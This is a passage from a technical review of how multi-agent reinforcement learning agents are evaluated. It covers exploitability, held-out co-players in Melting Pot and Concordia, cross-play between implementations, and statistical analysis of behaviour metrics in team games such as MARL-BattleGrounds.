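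The two agents differ much more in Elo. On the left side, the league agent is rated 600 points above the independent PPO agent, which implies a 97% chance of beating it in a match. League training therefore produced a much stronger player, but one almost as easy to exploit. People also beat the agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and using well-timed low kicks.

### One exploiter and two frozen copies

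In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) extended the test to three players with an agent called Solly, which plays a small version of Liar's Poker. Each player holds three hidden digits, each from 1 to 3. Players take turns either bidding on how many times a digit appears across all hands or challenging the last bid. When everyone else has challenged, the bidder may raise the bid once. The bidder then wins one point from each opponent if the bid was right and loses one point to each if it was wrong.

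The researchers trained a separate exploiter for each seat, for a million steps, with frozen copies of Solly in the other two seats. They measured each exploiter's average winnings per round. An exploiter that won every round with a successful bid would average 2 points.

Against a version of Solly trained for only 10,000 steps, the exploiters won an average of about 1.0 point per round. Against versions with much more training, they averaged about 0.25, with no clear difference between seats. That loss is split between the two copies of Solly, so each loses about an eighth of a point per round. An exploiter with a network four times as wide did no better, which makes it less likely that the network was too small. A different learning method might still win more, and Dewey and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound.

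### Why the measure weakens with more players

Even an exact value of this measure would give a weaker guarantee than it does in a two-player game. Suppose three players each show heads or tails. If one player differs from the other two, that player loses two points and the others gain one each. If all three match, no one gains or loses points.

If everyone tosses a fair coin, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. An exploiter facing two frozen coin-tossers averages 0 whatever it does, so the coin-tosser's exploitability is 0. But if the other two players agree always to show the same side, the coin-tosser differs from them half the time and loses 2 points each time, an average loss of 1 point per round. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, an opponent can't make an equilibrium player lose more by leaving the equilibrium.

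The same thing can happen by accident. Always showing heads is an equilibrium if all three players do it, and so is always showing tails, so an agent that learns either strategy has zero exploitability among its own copies. But if two players who learned to show heads meet one who learned to show tails, the player showing tails loses 2 points every round. The separately trained Diplomacy agents that couldn't coordinate with one another had a similar problem.

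In the Liar's Poker test, one attacker plays against two copies of Solly, so the test does not measure how one copy would do against two players who cooperate or happen to share a habit that hurts it. Researchers could train two exploiters together against a single frozen agent, but the result would depend on how closely the exploiters could coordinate. Dewey and colleagues acknowledge that with three or more players, an equilibrium doesn't offer the same worst-case guarantee. Li and colleagues add that methods for minimising exploitability usually don't scale to games with many agents.

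Exploitability also doesn't measure how well the group does. In *Mean-Field Diffuser*, Li, Wang and Jin (2026) model games with thousands of agents and prove separate bounds on what a single agent could gain by changing its behaviour and on the average reward of all the agents.

If the game isn't zero-sum, an exploiter rewarded for the victim's losses may ruin the game for both. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), every victim in a coin-collecting game scored zero against such an exploiter, which succeeded by refusing to collect coins. That result doesn't show any particular flaw in the victims, so the researchers allowed only exploiters whose play would be the best choice with some possible partner. One of these found a real weakness in a victim that always expected the two agents to pass each other clockwise. When the exploiter didn't, they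 blocked each other's way.

### The case for exploiting weak opponents

In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player breaks even against someone who throws rock 40% of the time, while a player who always throws paper earns 0.1 per round. Murgoci and colleagues argue that this difference matters in poker, where the same opponents may meet for hundreds or thousands of hands. The leading poker programs treat each hand separately, so they ignore what earlier hands reveal about an opponent.

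AlphaExploitem takes as input a record of all previous hands against its current opponent. It trained against strong earlier versions of itself, a wider range of its past versions, and hand-written opponents with typical human faults such as too much aggression or caution. The comparison agent was a version of an earlier program, AlphaHoldem, that trained only against its own strong past versions. Winnings are measured in big blinds, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets in a hand.

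| Winnings per hand against the flawed opponents from training | AlphaExploitem | AlphaHoldem-style agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc Hold'em | about 1.0 | about 0.5 |
| Kuhn poker | about 0.38 | about 0.03 |

Much of AlphaExploitem's gain came from adapting to the opponent, since its winnings fell by about half when the researchers hid the record of earlier hands. In Leduc, it did about twice as well as the AlphaHoldem-style agent against flawed opponents that neither had met in training. In Kuhn poker, its average winnings against unfamiliar opponents barely rose during training, although it captured a growing share of the maximum possible winnings against each one. It stayed close to break-even against equilibrium opponents.

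The flawed opponents in these tests never changed their strategy in response, but real ones might. A player who always throws paper to gain 0.1 points per round can lose one point per round to someone who notices and switches to scissors. If the opponent switches to scissors in only some rounds and otherwise keeps the 40–30–30 mixture, always throwing paper has a positive average score only while that share of rounds is below one in eleven. The rock-paper-scissors bot Greenberg exploited weak opponents and still had a very small worst loss among the 43 bots, which suggests that an agent can limit this risk by adapting.

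## Experiments with unfamiliar teammates and opponents

An exploiter trains only against one victim, but in a public game or a mixed team, an agent mostly meets players that have never encountered it and have their own habits. Tests with held-out players show whether an agent that does well among the players it trained with still does well among unfamiliar ones.

Strength and exploitability don't measure how well an agent plays with unfamiliar teammates. In the game Pure Coordination, two players who meet earn a reward only if they have chosen the same colour, and all colours are equally good. A group that settled on red and a group that settled on blue both score perfectly among themselves, but players from different groups earn nothing together, even though neither group is stronger or attacking the other.

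Researchers measure an agent's difficulty with unfamiliar teammates as the gap between its self-play and cross-play scores. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) adds "held-out cross-play", in which the partners come from different training methods. Entrants in a contest in the simulated world Neural MMO faced opponents they had not trained against, according to *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Hawili and colleagues gave their tournament winner unfamiliar teammates.

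### Melting Pot

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built a large test of this kind. Its games take place on small two-dimensional maps with two to sixteen players. Some are purely competitive, some purely cooperative, and many are a mixture. The test has five steps:

1. Researchers train a group of agents together in a game's environment, or "substrate", which consists of the map, the objects and the rules.
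2. The designers separately train a background population of bots, which the tested agents never meet in training.
3. Tested agents fill some of the seats and bots fill the rest. This combination of environment and bots is a "scenario". Nobody learns during the test.
4. The evaluator averages the rewards of the tested agents, leaving out those of the bots.
5. The evaluator rescales this average so that results from different games are comparable:

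score = (agents' return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

An agent that acts at random usually gets the lowest return, and an agent trained directly on the scenario usually gets the highest. Leibo and colleagues call the second agent an exploiter, but it is trained to earn reward for itself, not to beat one frozen agent.

Tested agents are the majority in "resident" scenarios and the minority in "visitor" scenarios, with bots filling the other seats. A third kind of scenario fills every seat with copies of one tested agent, to show what would happen if everyone behaved like it.

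*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a visitor scenario in which sixteen players grow berries of three colours. A berry is worth 2 points to a player who prefers its colour and 1 point to anyone else. At each step, an unripe berry ripens with probability 0.000005 times the number of plants of its colour. If all 348 plants have the same colour, about 0.61 berries ripen per step, but if the colours are evenly split, only 0.20 do. Four tested agents who prefer red join twelve bots that plant green. An all-green field is worth 0.61 points per step to players who prefer red, and an evenly split field is worth 0.27, so they do better by planting green with the majority.

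### Gains in training that disappeared

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning methods in 21 environments, for a billion steps each. They also trained "prosocial" versions, in which the players share their rewards.

In Stag Hunt, the best outcome requires players to cooperate, but cooperating is risky because others may not. Prosocial versions of two of the methods scored about as well as the self-interested versions in training, but scored closer to the random agent in the tests. The same happened in Bach or Stravinsky. Leibo and colleagues explain that the prosocial agents had met only cooperative partners in training, so uncooperative players could take advantage of them.

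Prosocial agents also did worse on average across the suite. But in Clean Up, where the berries stop growing unless someone cleans a river, they were the only agents that did significantly better than random play. Shared rewards probably help agents learn to do work that benefits the group, but they don't prepare agents for unfamiliar players that don't contribute.

In a game about running chemical reactions, one method did well in training and in the other scenarios, but poorly when every player was a copy of the same agent. Some of its agents had learned specialised jobs and relied on others to do the rest.

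In the cooking games, no method beat random play even in training, so a low test score there isn't evidence that the agents failed with unfamiliar players in particular.

### Where the score misleads

*Melting Pot 2.0* expanded the suite to more than 50 environments and 250 scenarios. The three learning methods had ranked V-MPO, OPRE, A3C in 2021, but in 2022 A3C, under a new name, came first, followed by V-MPO and OPRE. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason is that they had added a component that rescales rewards during learning, which V-MPO already had. The scenarios and the computing set-up had also changed. The ranking therefore depended partly on details unrelated to how well the methods handle unfamiliar players.

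The score also depends on its two reference agents. In a coin-collecting game, the random agent does so badly that every trained agent gets a high score, even though none of them learned to cooperate. Suppose the random agent gets −98 and the best agent gets +2. An agent that gets 0 then scores 98/100, or 0.98.

The upper end of the scale is set by an agent trained directly on the scenario, but in 16 scenarios that agent did no better than random play. Agapiou and colleagues trained a better replacement for five of these scenarios. In the other 11, the upper reference is too low, which makes the tested agents look better than they are. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the others because it stayed out of the competent bots' way.

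The main score also excludes what the background bots earn. Leibo and colleagues measured this separately and found that the bots usually earned more alongside prosocial agents, although the prosocial agents earned less. A company choosing an agent to work among people might care more about this second measure.

### Melting Pot since 2022

Some researchers use Melting Pot's games without its full test. *CoDreamer* (2024) trained and evaluated communicating agents in four of the games but left out the scenarios with bots, so its results concern cooperation among familiar partners. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tested agents with unfamiliar partners but used only three of the official bots, in a two-player version of a mining game.

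The largest test of outside entrants was a 2023 contest, described in *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan et al., 2024). Twenty-three teams reached the final evaluation, which covered 51 held-out scenarios in four environments, and eight of them beat the best standard learning method. For ten days beforehand, teams had received scores on 12 of the 51 scenarios and could adjust their agents in response, so the scenarios were not completely unknown.

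The winner used a hand-written policy for each environment. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the results to test whether the best entries were also the most cooperative. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social abilities it required, such as following conventions or returning favours. The reanalysis removed duplicate labels and any associated with higher scores, which left seven of the sixteen. It then modelled an entry's expected score as a product of seven factors, one per label. Each factor is the entry's level of that ability if the scenario requires it, and otherwise the entry's "base chance" of doing well.

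High-scoring entries had higher base chances of success, while some lower-scoring entries were better at following conventions and returning favours. Tešić and colleagues suggest that the leading entries may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward cooperation. If so, the choice of scenarios affected the ranking.

The model makes this finding somewhat likely in advance. Some labels apply to only a few scenarios, so the base chance is a factor in most of the products, and an entry with a high average score will tend to have a high base chance whatever its social abilities. General competence would produce the same pattern. The win by a hand-written entry is stronger evidence that the contest rewarded knowledge of its four environments.

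### Training with more varied company

If agents fail with strangers because they trained with agents that were too alike, more varied training should help. One set of experiments tested two kinds of variety in four games. In HarvestPatch, six players pick apples that regrow only if some are left. In Traffic Navigation, eight players try to reach their goals without colliding. Overcooked is a cooking game for two players, and in Capture the Flag two teams of two compete.

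The researchers first varied the number of training maps from 1 to 10,000 and tested the agents on 100 new maps. With about 1,000 training maps, the performance gap between familiar and new maps almost disappeared in all four games. Agents trained on more maps usually did slightly worse on the maps they knew. In Capture the Flag, agents trained on 100 maps had the highest Elo rating on a familiar map, but the rating on new maps kept rising as the number of training maps increased to 10,000.

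In HarvestPatch, an agent's score could depend heavily on its companions. The highest scores went to agents that had trained on one map and played in a group trained on 10,000, while the lowest went to agents that had trained on 10,000 maps and played in a group trained on one. An agent's own reward was therefore a poor measure of how well it had learned.

The researchers then varied the size of the training population, from one agent to eight, or sixteen in Capture the Flag. To measure how differently the agents in a population behave, they introduced expected action variation. They collect game states by letting the agents play, and compare the probabilities that two agents give to each action in the same state. The difference between two agents in one state is the total variation distance:

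½ × sum over actions of |first agent's probability − second agent's probability|

If one agent turns left 80% of the time and right 20%, and another does each half the time, the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. Averaged over agents and states, the measure runs from 0, when all agents act alike, to 1, when they never choose the same action. Computing it requires no knowledge of the game, but it doesn't distinguish different actions from different strategies, so two routes to the same apple count as variety.

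Larger populations had higher expected action variation in all four games. The effect on results was less consistent:

| Game | More varied behaviour in larger populations? | Better results? |
|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | yes | no |
| Traffic Navigation | yes | no |
| Overcooked | yes | yes |
| Capture the Flag | yes | yes |

Going from one agent to two produced most of the improvement. The tests paired agents from different populations, but all of them had learned with the same algorithm on the same map, so the results are only weak evidence about unfamiliar agents that learned in another way.

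*PopGen* (2026) generates training partners that behave in different ways. It found that most agents in Overcooked populations produced by self-play and by Fictitious Co-Play concentrated on fetching onions, even though Fictitious Co-Play varies its partners' skill. An agent trained with them rarely had to fetch any, and didn't do so when it met a new partner. Larger PopGen populations were more diverse, and agents trained on them scored higher with their worst held-out partner.

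### The Concordia contest

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues applied Melting Pot's design to language-model agents in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025). In their 2024 contest, every entry used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Entrants wrote the code around it, which could store memories, do calculations and choose what to ask the model.

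The agents played in five text-based settings, including ones where friends choose a pub, merchants haggle over fruit, and workers decide whether to strike. Another language model acted as game master and decided what happened after each action. Entrants could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers ranked the 25 teams on 14 held-out ones, which used the same five settings with different times, places, group sizes and co-players. Several entrants reported much lower scores on the held-out scenarios. The average entry scored 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1.

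The organisers ranked the whole field by Elo and by several voting rules. The five best entries by Elo then played against one another and a baseline called the rational agent. The table shows these six agents' places, with "=" marking a tie.

| Agent | Elo, whole field | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Each run as a ballot | Elo, final six | Voting rules, final six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
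| megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2= | 6 | 4 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| super agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4= | 4 | 5 |
| cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| loss aversion agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4= | 3 | 3 |
| rational agent | 16 | 15= | 14= | 14 | 16= | 5 | 6 |

The order of the whole field depended on the ranking rule because the leading entries were close. Only 26 Elo points separated first place from fifth, which gives the leader a 54% chance of beating the fifth-placed entry. Among the final six, Elo and all three voting rules put the same three agents on top, in the same order. But all four methods used the same games, so their agreement doesn't show that a second tournament would produce the same order, especially since second and third place were only 5 Elo points apart.

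The ranking rule also affected who reached the final. The eventual winner, cgcal, qualified because the organisers took the top five by Elo. If they had used ranked pairs, or counted each run as a separate ballot, cgcal would not have qualified.

Megamind led or shared the lead under four of the five rules in the first phase, which tested agents mainly with the organisers' own background players. In the final, which tested agents with other strong entries, it finished last of six by Elo. Performance with one group of unfamiliar players was a poor predictor of performance with the other.

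### Another seed or another implementation

Agents from separate teams may differ in many small ways, but researchers usually test cross-play between seeds of a single implementation. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked whether this shortcut is misleading.

One study used Other-Play, a training method that discourages arbitrary conventions, in the cooperative game Yokai. It trained 22 implementations, which differed in details such as network type, learning-rate schedule and number of layers, with eight seeds each. It excluded the 11 implementations that scored below 5 in self-play, because weak agents would do badly with any partner. Each pair's cross-play score is the average over both seat assignments.

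| Partners | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same implementation, different seeds | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Different implementations | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

Changing the implementation had no measurable effect beyond that of changing the seed, so for this method and game, testing with different seeds is a reasonable substitute for testing with different implementations. But one team wrote all the variants, and separate teams might interpret a method's description in ways this team didn't think of. Half of the implementations were also excluded for being too weak, though real partners might be that weak.

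The result covers only cooperative play and one training method, which was designed to make agents compatible. It does not show whether agents from a separate implementation would be harder to play with than agents from another seed in a game that mixes cooperation with conflict, such as Diplomacy.

### Who builds the strangers

The choice of unfamiliar players can determine which agent scores higher. Suppose that in a two-player stag hunt, two players who both hunt the stag get 4 points each, a player who hunts the stag alone gets 0, and a player who hunts a hare always gets 2. If a share q of the background population hunts the stag, an agent that always hunts the stag averages 4q and one that always hunts hares averages 2. The stag hunter therefore scores higher only if more than half of the background population hunts the stag. A result such as the poor performance of Melting Pot's prosocial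 agents likewise depends on how many uncooperative bots the designers included.

Melting Pot chooses how each bot should behave, then rewards it for particular events, such as cleaning the river. For complex behaviour, it joins several learned skills with a short program, as in a bot that cleans only when others do. It checks candidates in 10 to 30 games and rejects those that don't behave as intended. This makes it clear what each scenario tests, but the bots can only contain behaviour that the designers thought of or that training happened to produce. Concordia deliberately made most co-players open to cooperation, so an agent that trusts everyone had an advantage there that it might not have elsewhere.

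Experiments in Overcooked suggest that more varied evaluation partners produce rankings closer to those from games with people. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) ranked five training methods using several sets of partners and compared each ranking with the one from human games. The most diverse set gave the closest match. In one kitchen the two rankings were identical, and in another they differed only in the order of two neighbouring methods.

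*CooT* (2025) found that the choice of partners mattered less. It tested its own method and three competing methods with two more sets of partners, chosen at random instead of for variety, and the methods' relative performance stayed about the same. The three sets probably came from the same pool of generated partners, though, so the comparison doesn't show how the methods would perform with partners from another research group.

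## Counting what agents do in play

A tournament can show that an agent plays badly with unfamiliar players, but not why. The simplest way to find out is to choose events in advance, such as passes or kills, count them in recorded games, and compare the counts with the agents' strength or training time.

### Two-against-two football

In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained 32 agents to play simulated football in teams of two. Each player was a two-armed sphere that could speed up, turn and jump. Each match used four agents drawn at random, so teammates and opponents kept changing.

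The game was new, so it had no human players or scripted bots to test against. The researchers instead played a million matches among ten teams they had trained in different ways. They applied Nash averaging, which gave weight to only three teams. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. These percentages count draws as successes, so they are weaker evidence of a cycle than win rates would be. Elo ranked B first and A fifth, which would have made B the favourite against A. The researchers used all three teams as the fixed opponents for measuring progress.

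Early in training, the players ran towards the ball faster and faster, and teammates spent less time at least 5 metres apart. Later they chased the ball less and spread out again. A kick counted as a pass if a teammate made the next kick, and as an interception if an opponent did. The overall rates of both stayed flat, but passes of more than 10 metres became much more common, until they were as frequent as interceptions over that distance, which did not increase. If the players had only learned to kick harder, long interceptions should have increased too, so the counts suggest better passing.

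The ball-chasing count is weaker evidence because training directly rewarded players for moving towards the ball, but not for passing. An automatic procedure later reduced the weight of the ball-chasing reward, so the rise and fall in ball-chasing may reflect that change.

Liu and colleagues also set up a situation in which passing was the sensible choice. One player had the ball, two opponents stood in front of it, and a teammate waited on the left or the right. They ran 100 trials per side. With the teammate on one side, an early version of the agent completed 0 passes and opponents intercepted the ball 100 times. On the other side, it completed 31 passes, with 90 interceptions. A much later version completed 76 passes with 24 interceptions on the first side, and 56 passes with 27 interceptions on the second. Some of the early version's 31 passes were probably accidental, because any two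 successive kicks by teammates count as a pass and the researchers describe that version as always trying to dribble.

A third test changed one thing a player observed, such as its teammate's position, and measured how much the player's choice of action changed. As training went on, the teammate's position came to affect that choice more than either opponent's position did. Unlike a count of passes, this test can show that the teammate's position influences the player.

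*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) studied human-shaped players with 56 controllable joints. Its statistics come from matches against 13 held-out agents that stayed the same throughout training, so changes in the opponents could not explain changes in the counts. One statistic, division of labour, is the share of time in which exactly one player of a team is within 2 metres of the ball. Another, taken from the analysis of human football, estimates how likely a player without the ball would be to score after receiving a pass. Stronger teams moved better and showed more teamwork.

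### Comparing counts with ratings

*How does AI play football?* (Scott, Fujii and Onishi, 2021) correlates 16 statistics about passes and shots with agents' playing strength. The researchers trained agents in Google Research Football against the simulator's easy, medium and hard bots, and saved five versions at each level. They then rated the 15 agents from 5,250 matches using TrueSkill, a system related to Elo that also estimates the uncertainty of each rating.

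Stronger agents took more shots (a correlation of +0.77) and completed a larger share of their passes (+0.62). They also tended to attempt fewer passes (−0.5), although this last correlation fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Each training set-up produced five of the 15 agents, so the agents are not independent cases. If agents shoot more and play better as they train for longer, shots and ratings will rise together even if extra shots don't help. A statistic can also be hard to interpret. Betweenness measures how often a player is a link on the shortest passing route between two others, and its spread across the team was larger for stronger agents. Scott and colleagues take this as a sign of balanced passing, but a large spread means that a few players link most of the passes, which could suggest the opposite.

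### Nine teams and 11,192 metrics

The most detailed recent study uses MARL-BattleGrounds, a game that Hawili and colleagues presented in October 2026. Two teams of five fight on a small map, and each team has a Mage, a Warrior, a Hunter, a Rogue and a Priest. The Priest heals teammates but cannot attack. Every class has a powerful ability, called an Ultimate, that it can use once every 30 ticks. In each tick, all players make one move at the same time. A kill earns one point, or two if the victim dies in its own Red Zone, a strip at its team's end of the map. The first team to reach 20 points wins, and if neither does so within 300 ticks, the game is a draw.

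Nine entrants played 7,200 games, 200 for each pairing. Six were agents trained by different methods, and three were hand-written programs. The trained agents took the top six places. The winner, which used a version of independent PPO with memory, reached an Elo rating of 1,441 in a field that averaged 1,200.

The simulator reproduces a game exactly from the same inputs, so the researchers replayed all 7,200 games and recorded 11,192 metrics for each. Most of these measure who did what to whom, such as how much the Priest healed each teammate. The researchers compared entrants on 145 whole-team metrics, 138 of which differed between them. They converted counts into rates per 100 ticks because games varied in length.

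They compared each metric with Elo by rank correlation, which uses only the order of the entrants. If d is the difference between an entrant's place by Elo and its place by the metric, then for nine entrants:

ρ = 1 − (sum of d²) / 120

The value is +1 if the two orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The p-value is the share of the 362,880 possible orderings of nine ratings that give a correlation at least as strong as the one observed.

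| Team metric | Rank correlation with Elo | p | p after correction for 138 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of kills that a Warrior's Ultimate helped | −0.95 | 0.00035 | 0.049 |
| Damage added by the Mage's aura | +0.92 | 0.001 | 0.18 |
| Distance between teammates | −0.90 | 0.002 | 0.27 |
| Share of basic healing that restored missing health | +0.90 | 0.002 | 0.27 |
| Share of kills with two or more helpers | +0.85 | 0.006 | 0.71 |
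| Deaths | −0.83 | 0.008 | 0.89 |
| Kills | +0.02 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Ticks with two or more attackers | −0.02 | 0.98 | 1 |

Stronger teams died less but did not kill faster. They also stood closer together, which matters because the Mage's and Warrior's auras help only nearby teammates. The share of healing that restored missing health rose from 46% for the lowest-rated entrant to 81% for the winner. Attacking at the same time was unrelated to strength.

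The result for kills depends on counting them per tick. A team needs 20 points to win, so kills per game would probably have risen with Elo.

Kills were also a misleading measure of success in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), which compared three kinds of agent in team combat, with 1,000 games per pairing. The agent that used a single learned policy had the highest ratio of kills to deaths, but it won only 16.8% of its games against a hand-written agent and 19.2% against one in which a language model chose between learned skills.

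### Why only one trend survived

If none of the 138 metrics were related to team strength, about seven would still have a p-value below 0.05. If the metrics were also independent of one another, the chance of at least one such false result would be 99.9%. A researcher who tests many metrics is therefore likely to find some that seem to separate strong teams from weak ones only by chance.

Hawili and colleagues corrected for this in two ways. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05. The smallest p-value here, 0.00035, stays just under 0.05 when multiplied by 138. The corrected value for the distance between teammates is 0.27, so testing 138 useless metrics could produce a trend this strong up to about a quarter of the time.

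The other correction, by Westfall and Young, shuffles the ratings many times and records the strongest correlation that any metric reaches in each shuffle. It is less severe when metrics overlap, such as distance between teammates and time spent inside an aura. Again, only the trend for the Warrior's Ultimate remained significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.029.

The other trends may still be real. With nine entrants, a metric needs a correlation of about 0.95 to pass, so the test can detect only an almost perfect order. More games would not help much, because they would make each entrant's metrics more precise without adding entrants. The researchers call these trends exploratory, meaning that they suggest what to test on new data, which the monthly tournaments planned from January 2027 could supply.

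Even the surviving trend can be explained more simply by the difference between hand-written and learned entrants than by strength. The three hand-written programs, which are also the three weakest entrants, get 14% of their kills from the Warrior's Ultimate, compared with 3–4% for the six learned entrants. Any habit that separates the programs from the learned teams will correlate with Elo, whether or not it affects results. If the programs had the three highest values of some metric and the learned teams were in random order, the metric's correlation with Elo would still average −0.68.

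In their football study, Scott and colleagues found p-values below 0.05 for 12 of the 16 statistics, but did not correct for the number of tests. Applying Holm's method to their published p-values leaves three statistics significant: the number of shots, the average betweenness, and a measure of how rarely the ball reaches the least-used player, who is probably the goalkeeper. The correction doesn't solve the problem that the agents come from only three training set-ups.

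### When the reward pays for the metric

Behaviour metrics also helped to design the training in MARL-BattleGrounds. With an earlier reward, teams learned to hide in their own Red Zones, and most of the Priest's healing went to teammates at full health. Hawili and colleagues noticed both problems in the metrics and changed the reward. On top of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the final version includes these payments:

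| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Kill | +0.05 to each agent whose attack landed on that tick, and to a Priest whose useful healing reached one of them |
| Kill in the enemy's Red Zone | a further +0.10 to the same agents |
| Death of a teammate | −0.05 to every agent, and a further −0.10 in the team's own Red Zone |
| Damage, or healing that restores missing health | +0.001 per health point to the agent responsible |
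| Teammate within the Priest's healing range | +0.001 per tick to every agent, for each such teammate outside the Red Zone |
| Standing in its own Red Zone | −0.002 per tick to that agent |

Three of the six learning methods received an equivalent version that pays the whole team.

If a Priest kept all four teammates within range for a 250-tick game, every agent would earn a reward of 1.0, the same as for a win. The change seems to have worked, since the learned teams made 16 to 19 kills per game by the end of training, up from 6 to 13 at an earlier stage. But kills also earn reward, so the tournament is a better check because its official score excludes these rewards.

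The reward also makes several trends in the earlier table less informative. Training rewarded the learned teams for avoiding deaths, healing usefully and staying near the Priest, and it rewarded more agents when several contributed to a kill. The hand-written programs had no such training. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore exist only because the learned teams did what the reward encouraged. Differences among the six learned teams are more informative, because all six were rewarded for the same events.

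### Puzzles that no entrant solved

The Elo ratings ranked the agents clearly but did not show what all of them lacked. Hawili and colleagues designed eight endgame puzzles in which a team is close to losing and has 5 to 10 ticks to win against a hand-written opponent. They checked in the simulator that each puzzle has at least one winning line. In one puzzle, the Hunter has to trap an enemy and then stop shooting, because any damage would free it. Meanwhile, the Priest has to keep the Hunter alive as bait for the enemy Warrior.

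Each of the nine entrants played every puzzle 256 times. Together they won 23 of 18,432 games, and no entrant did significantly better than a player that chose random legal moves. The entrant with the most wins, 11, had finished fifth in the tournament, and the second-placed entrant won none.

The metrics explain most of the losses. In five of the puzzles, nearly all the losses came within two ticks, when the opponent killed a weak, unprotected teammate. In one of these, the victim in 97% of losses was a Priest with one health point. However, the positions are extreme, and solving them can involve risks that would be foolish earlier in a game. The puzzles therefore show that the agents lack particular skills, but they can't be used to rank the agents, which won almost none of them.

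Counts were also useful for studying a team controlled by Qwen3.5-9B, a small open language model. The model chose a legal move 99.97% of the time but won none of its 90 games against the nine entrants. It decided not to attack in about 95% of its moves, and its players stood 6.8 map units apart on average, compared with 2.9 for its opponents. It had no memory of earlier turns and its reasoning mode was off, so the result is weak evidence of what larger models could do.

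### A stranger in the winning team

The researchers also replaced one member of the winning team with a player of the same class trained with another method. They tested all five classes with all five other learning methods, and added random players for comparison. Every line-up played from the same 1,800 starting positions, so the replacement was the only planned difference.

Of the 25 learned strangers, 24 reduced the team's result by between 0.8 and 7.2 points per game. Four of them made the winning team lose more games than it won. The table shows the reduction averaged over the five classes.

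| Learning method of the stranger | Place in the tournament | Points lost per game | Distance from teammates, compared with its own team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent MAPPO | 3rd | 1.2 | 0.08 closer |
| QMIX | 4th | 2.1 | 0.02 farther |
| Feedforward IPPO | 5th | 3.2 | 0.30 farther |
| Feedforward MAPPO | 6th | 4.1 | 0.58 farther |
| PQN-VDN | 2nd | 4.1 | 1.37 farther |

PQN-VDN came second in the tournament, yet its agents were among the worst replacements. They stay closer together than any other team when they play with each other, but they don't stay close to players from another method. The other four agents on the team didn't adapt to the replacement either. They stood almost exactly where they always did, and the Priest healed 19 of the 20 replacements in the other roles less well than it healed the players they replaced.

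Within each class, strangers that stood farther from their teammates lost their teams more points, with an average rank correlation of −0.84. The swap shows that the strangers caused the loss, but not that distance was the reason. A player that doesn't understand its teammates may stand in the wrong place and also attack the wrong enemy. To test distance alone, researchers would have to change where a player stands without changing its other choices. The comparison also used only one trained team per method, so another seed might change the order.

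### Six games with an expert

An expert human controlling all five players also beat the tournament winner in all three of their games, 21–4, 20–8 and 21–1. Like the agents, the expert saw only what their own team could see. No other entrant had beaten the winner by more than 14 points in 960 games on the same maps.

The expert was the game's lead developer and designer, and had played similar games for over 20 years. They could think for as long as they liked before each move. Three wins in three games give a Wilson interval of 44% to 100% for the expert's win rate, although the margins were so large that luck is unlikely to explain them. The games show that the winning agent can be beaten badly, but not how it would do against ordinary players.

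The main difference was timing. The agents used 51% of their Ultimates on the first tick they were available, compared with 25% for the expert. The Mage's Ultimate increases its damage for five ticks. The expert's Mage had an enemy within reach 14 of the 15 times it used this ability, while the agents' Mage had none within reach in 16 uses.

The expert also used 89% of Ultimates within four ticks of a teammate's, compared with 57% for the agents. To estimate how many would coincide by chance, Hawili and colleagues shifted each player's Ultimates by a random number of ticks and recounted, 2,000 times. The chance level was about 60%, so the agents' 57% is not evidence of coordination. The expert had an advantage because one person made all five decisions, while each agent decided separately.

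In three more games, the expert played the Mage alongside four of the winner's agents, against PQN-VDN. The mixed team won two, with margins similar to when the agents played on their own, but the expert gave the partnership 1 out of 7 for fluency, trust and predictability. From the game results alone, they would have appeared to work together normally.

### Six shares in a strategy game

*RTSGameBench* uses a much shorter list of six metrics: resources gathered, resources spent, army strength, the average value of the units produced, enemies destroyed, and how much of the map the player can see. Each is the agent's share relative to the other players, scaled so that 0.5 is an even share. A share is easier to interpret than a raw count because everyone's totals grow in a long game.

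The researchers removed parts of their agent, which uses the language model Gemini 3.7 Flash, and had each version play 30 duels against a built-in opponent.

| Version of the agent | Win rate | Resources gathered | Resources spent | Army strength | Unit quality | Enemies destroyed | Map seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 43% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Without replanning | 33% | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
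| Without memory | 20% | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Without images | 20% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
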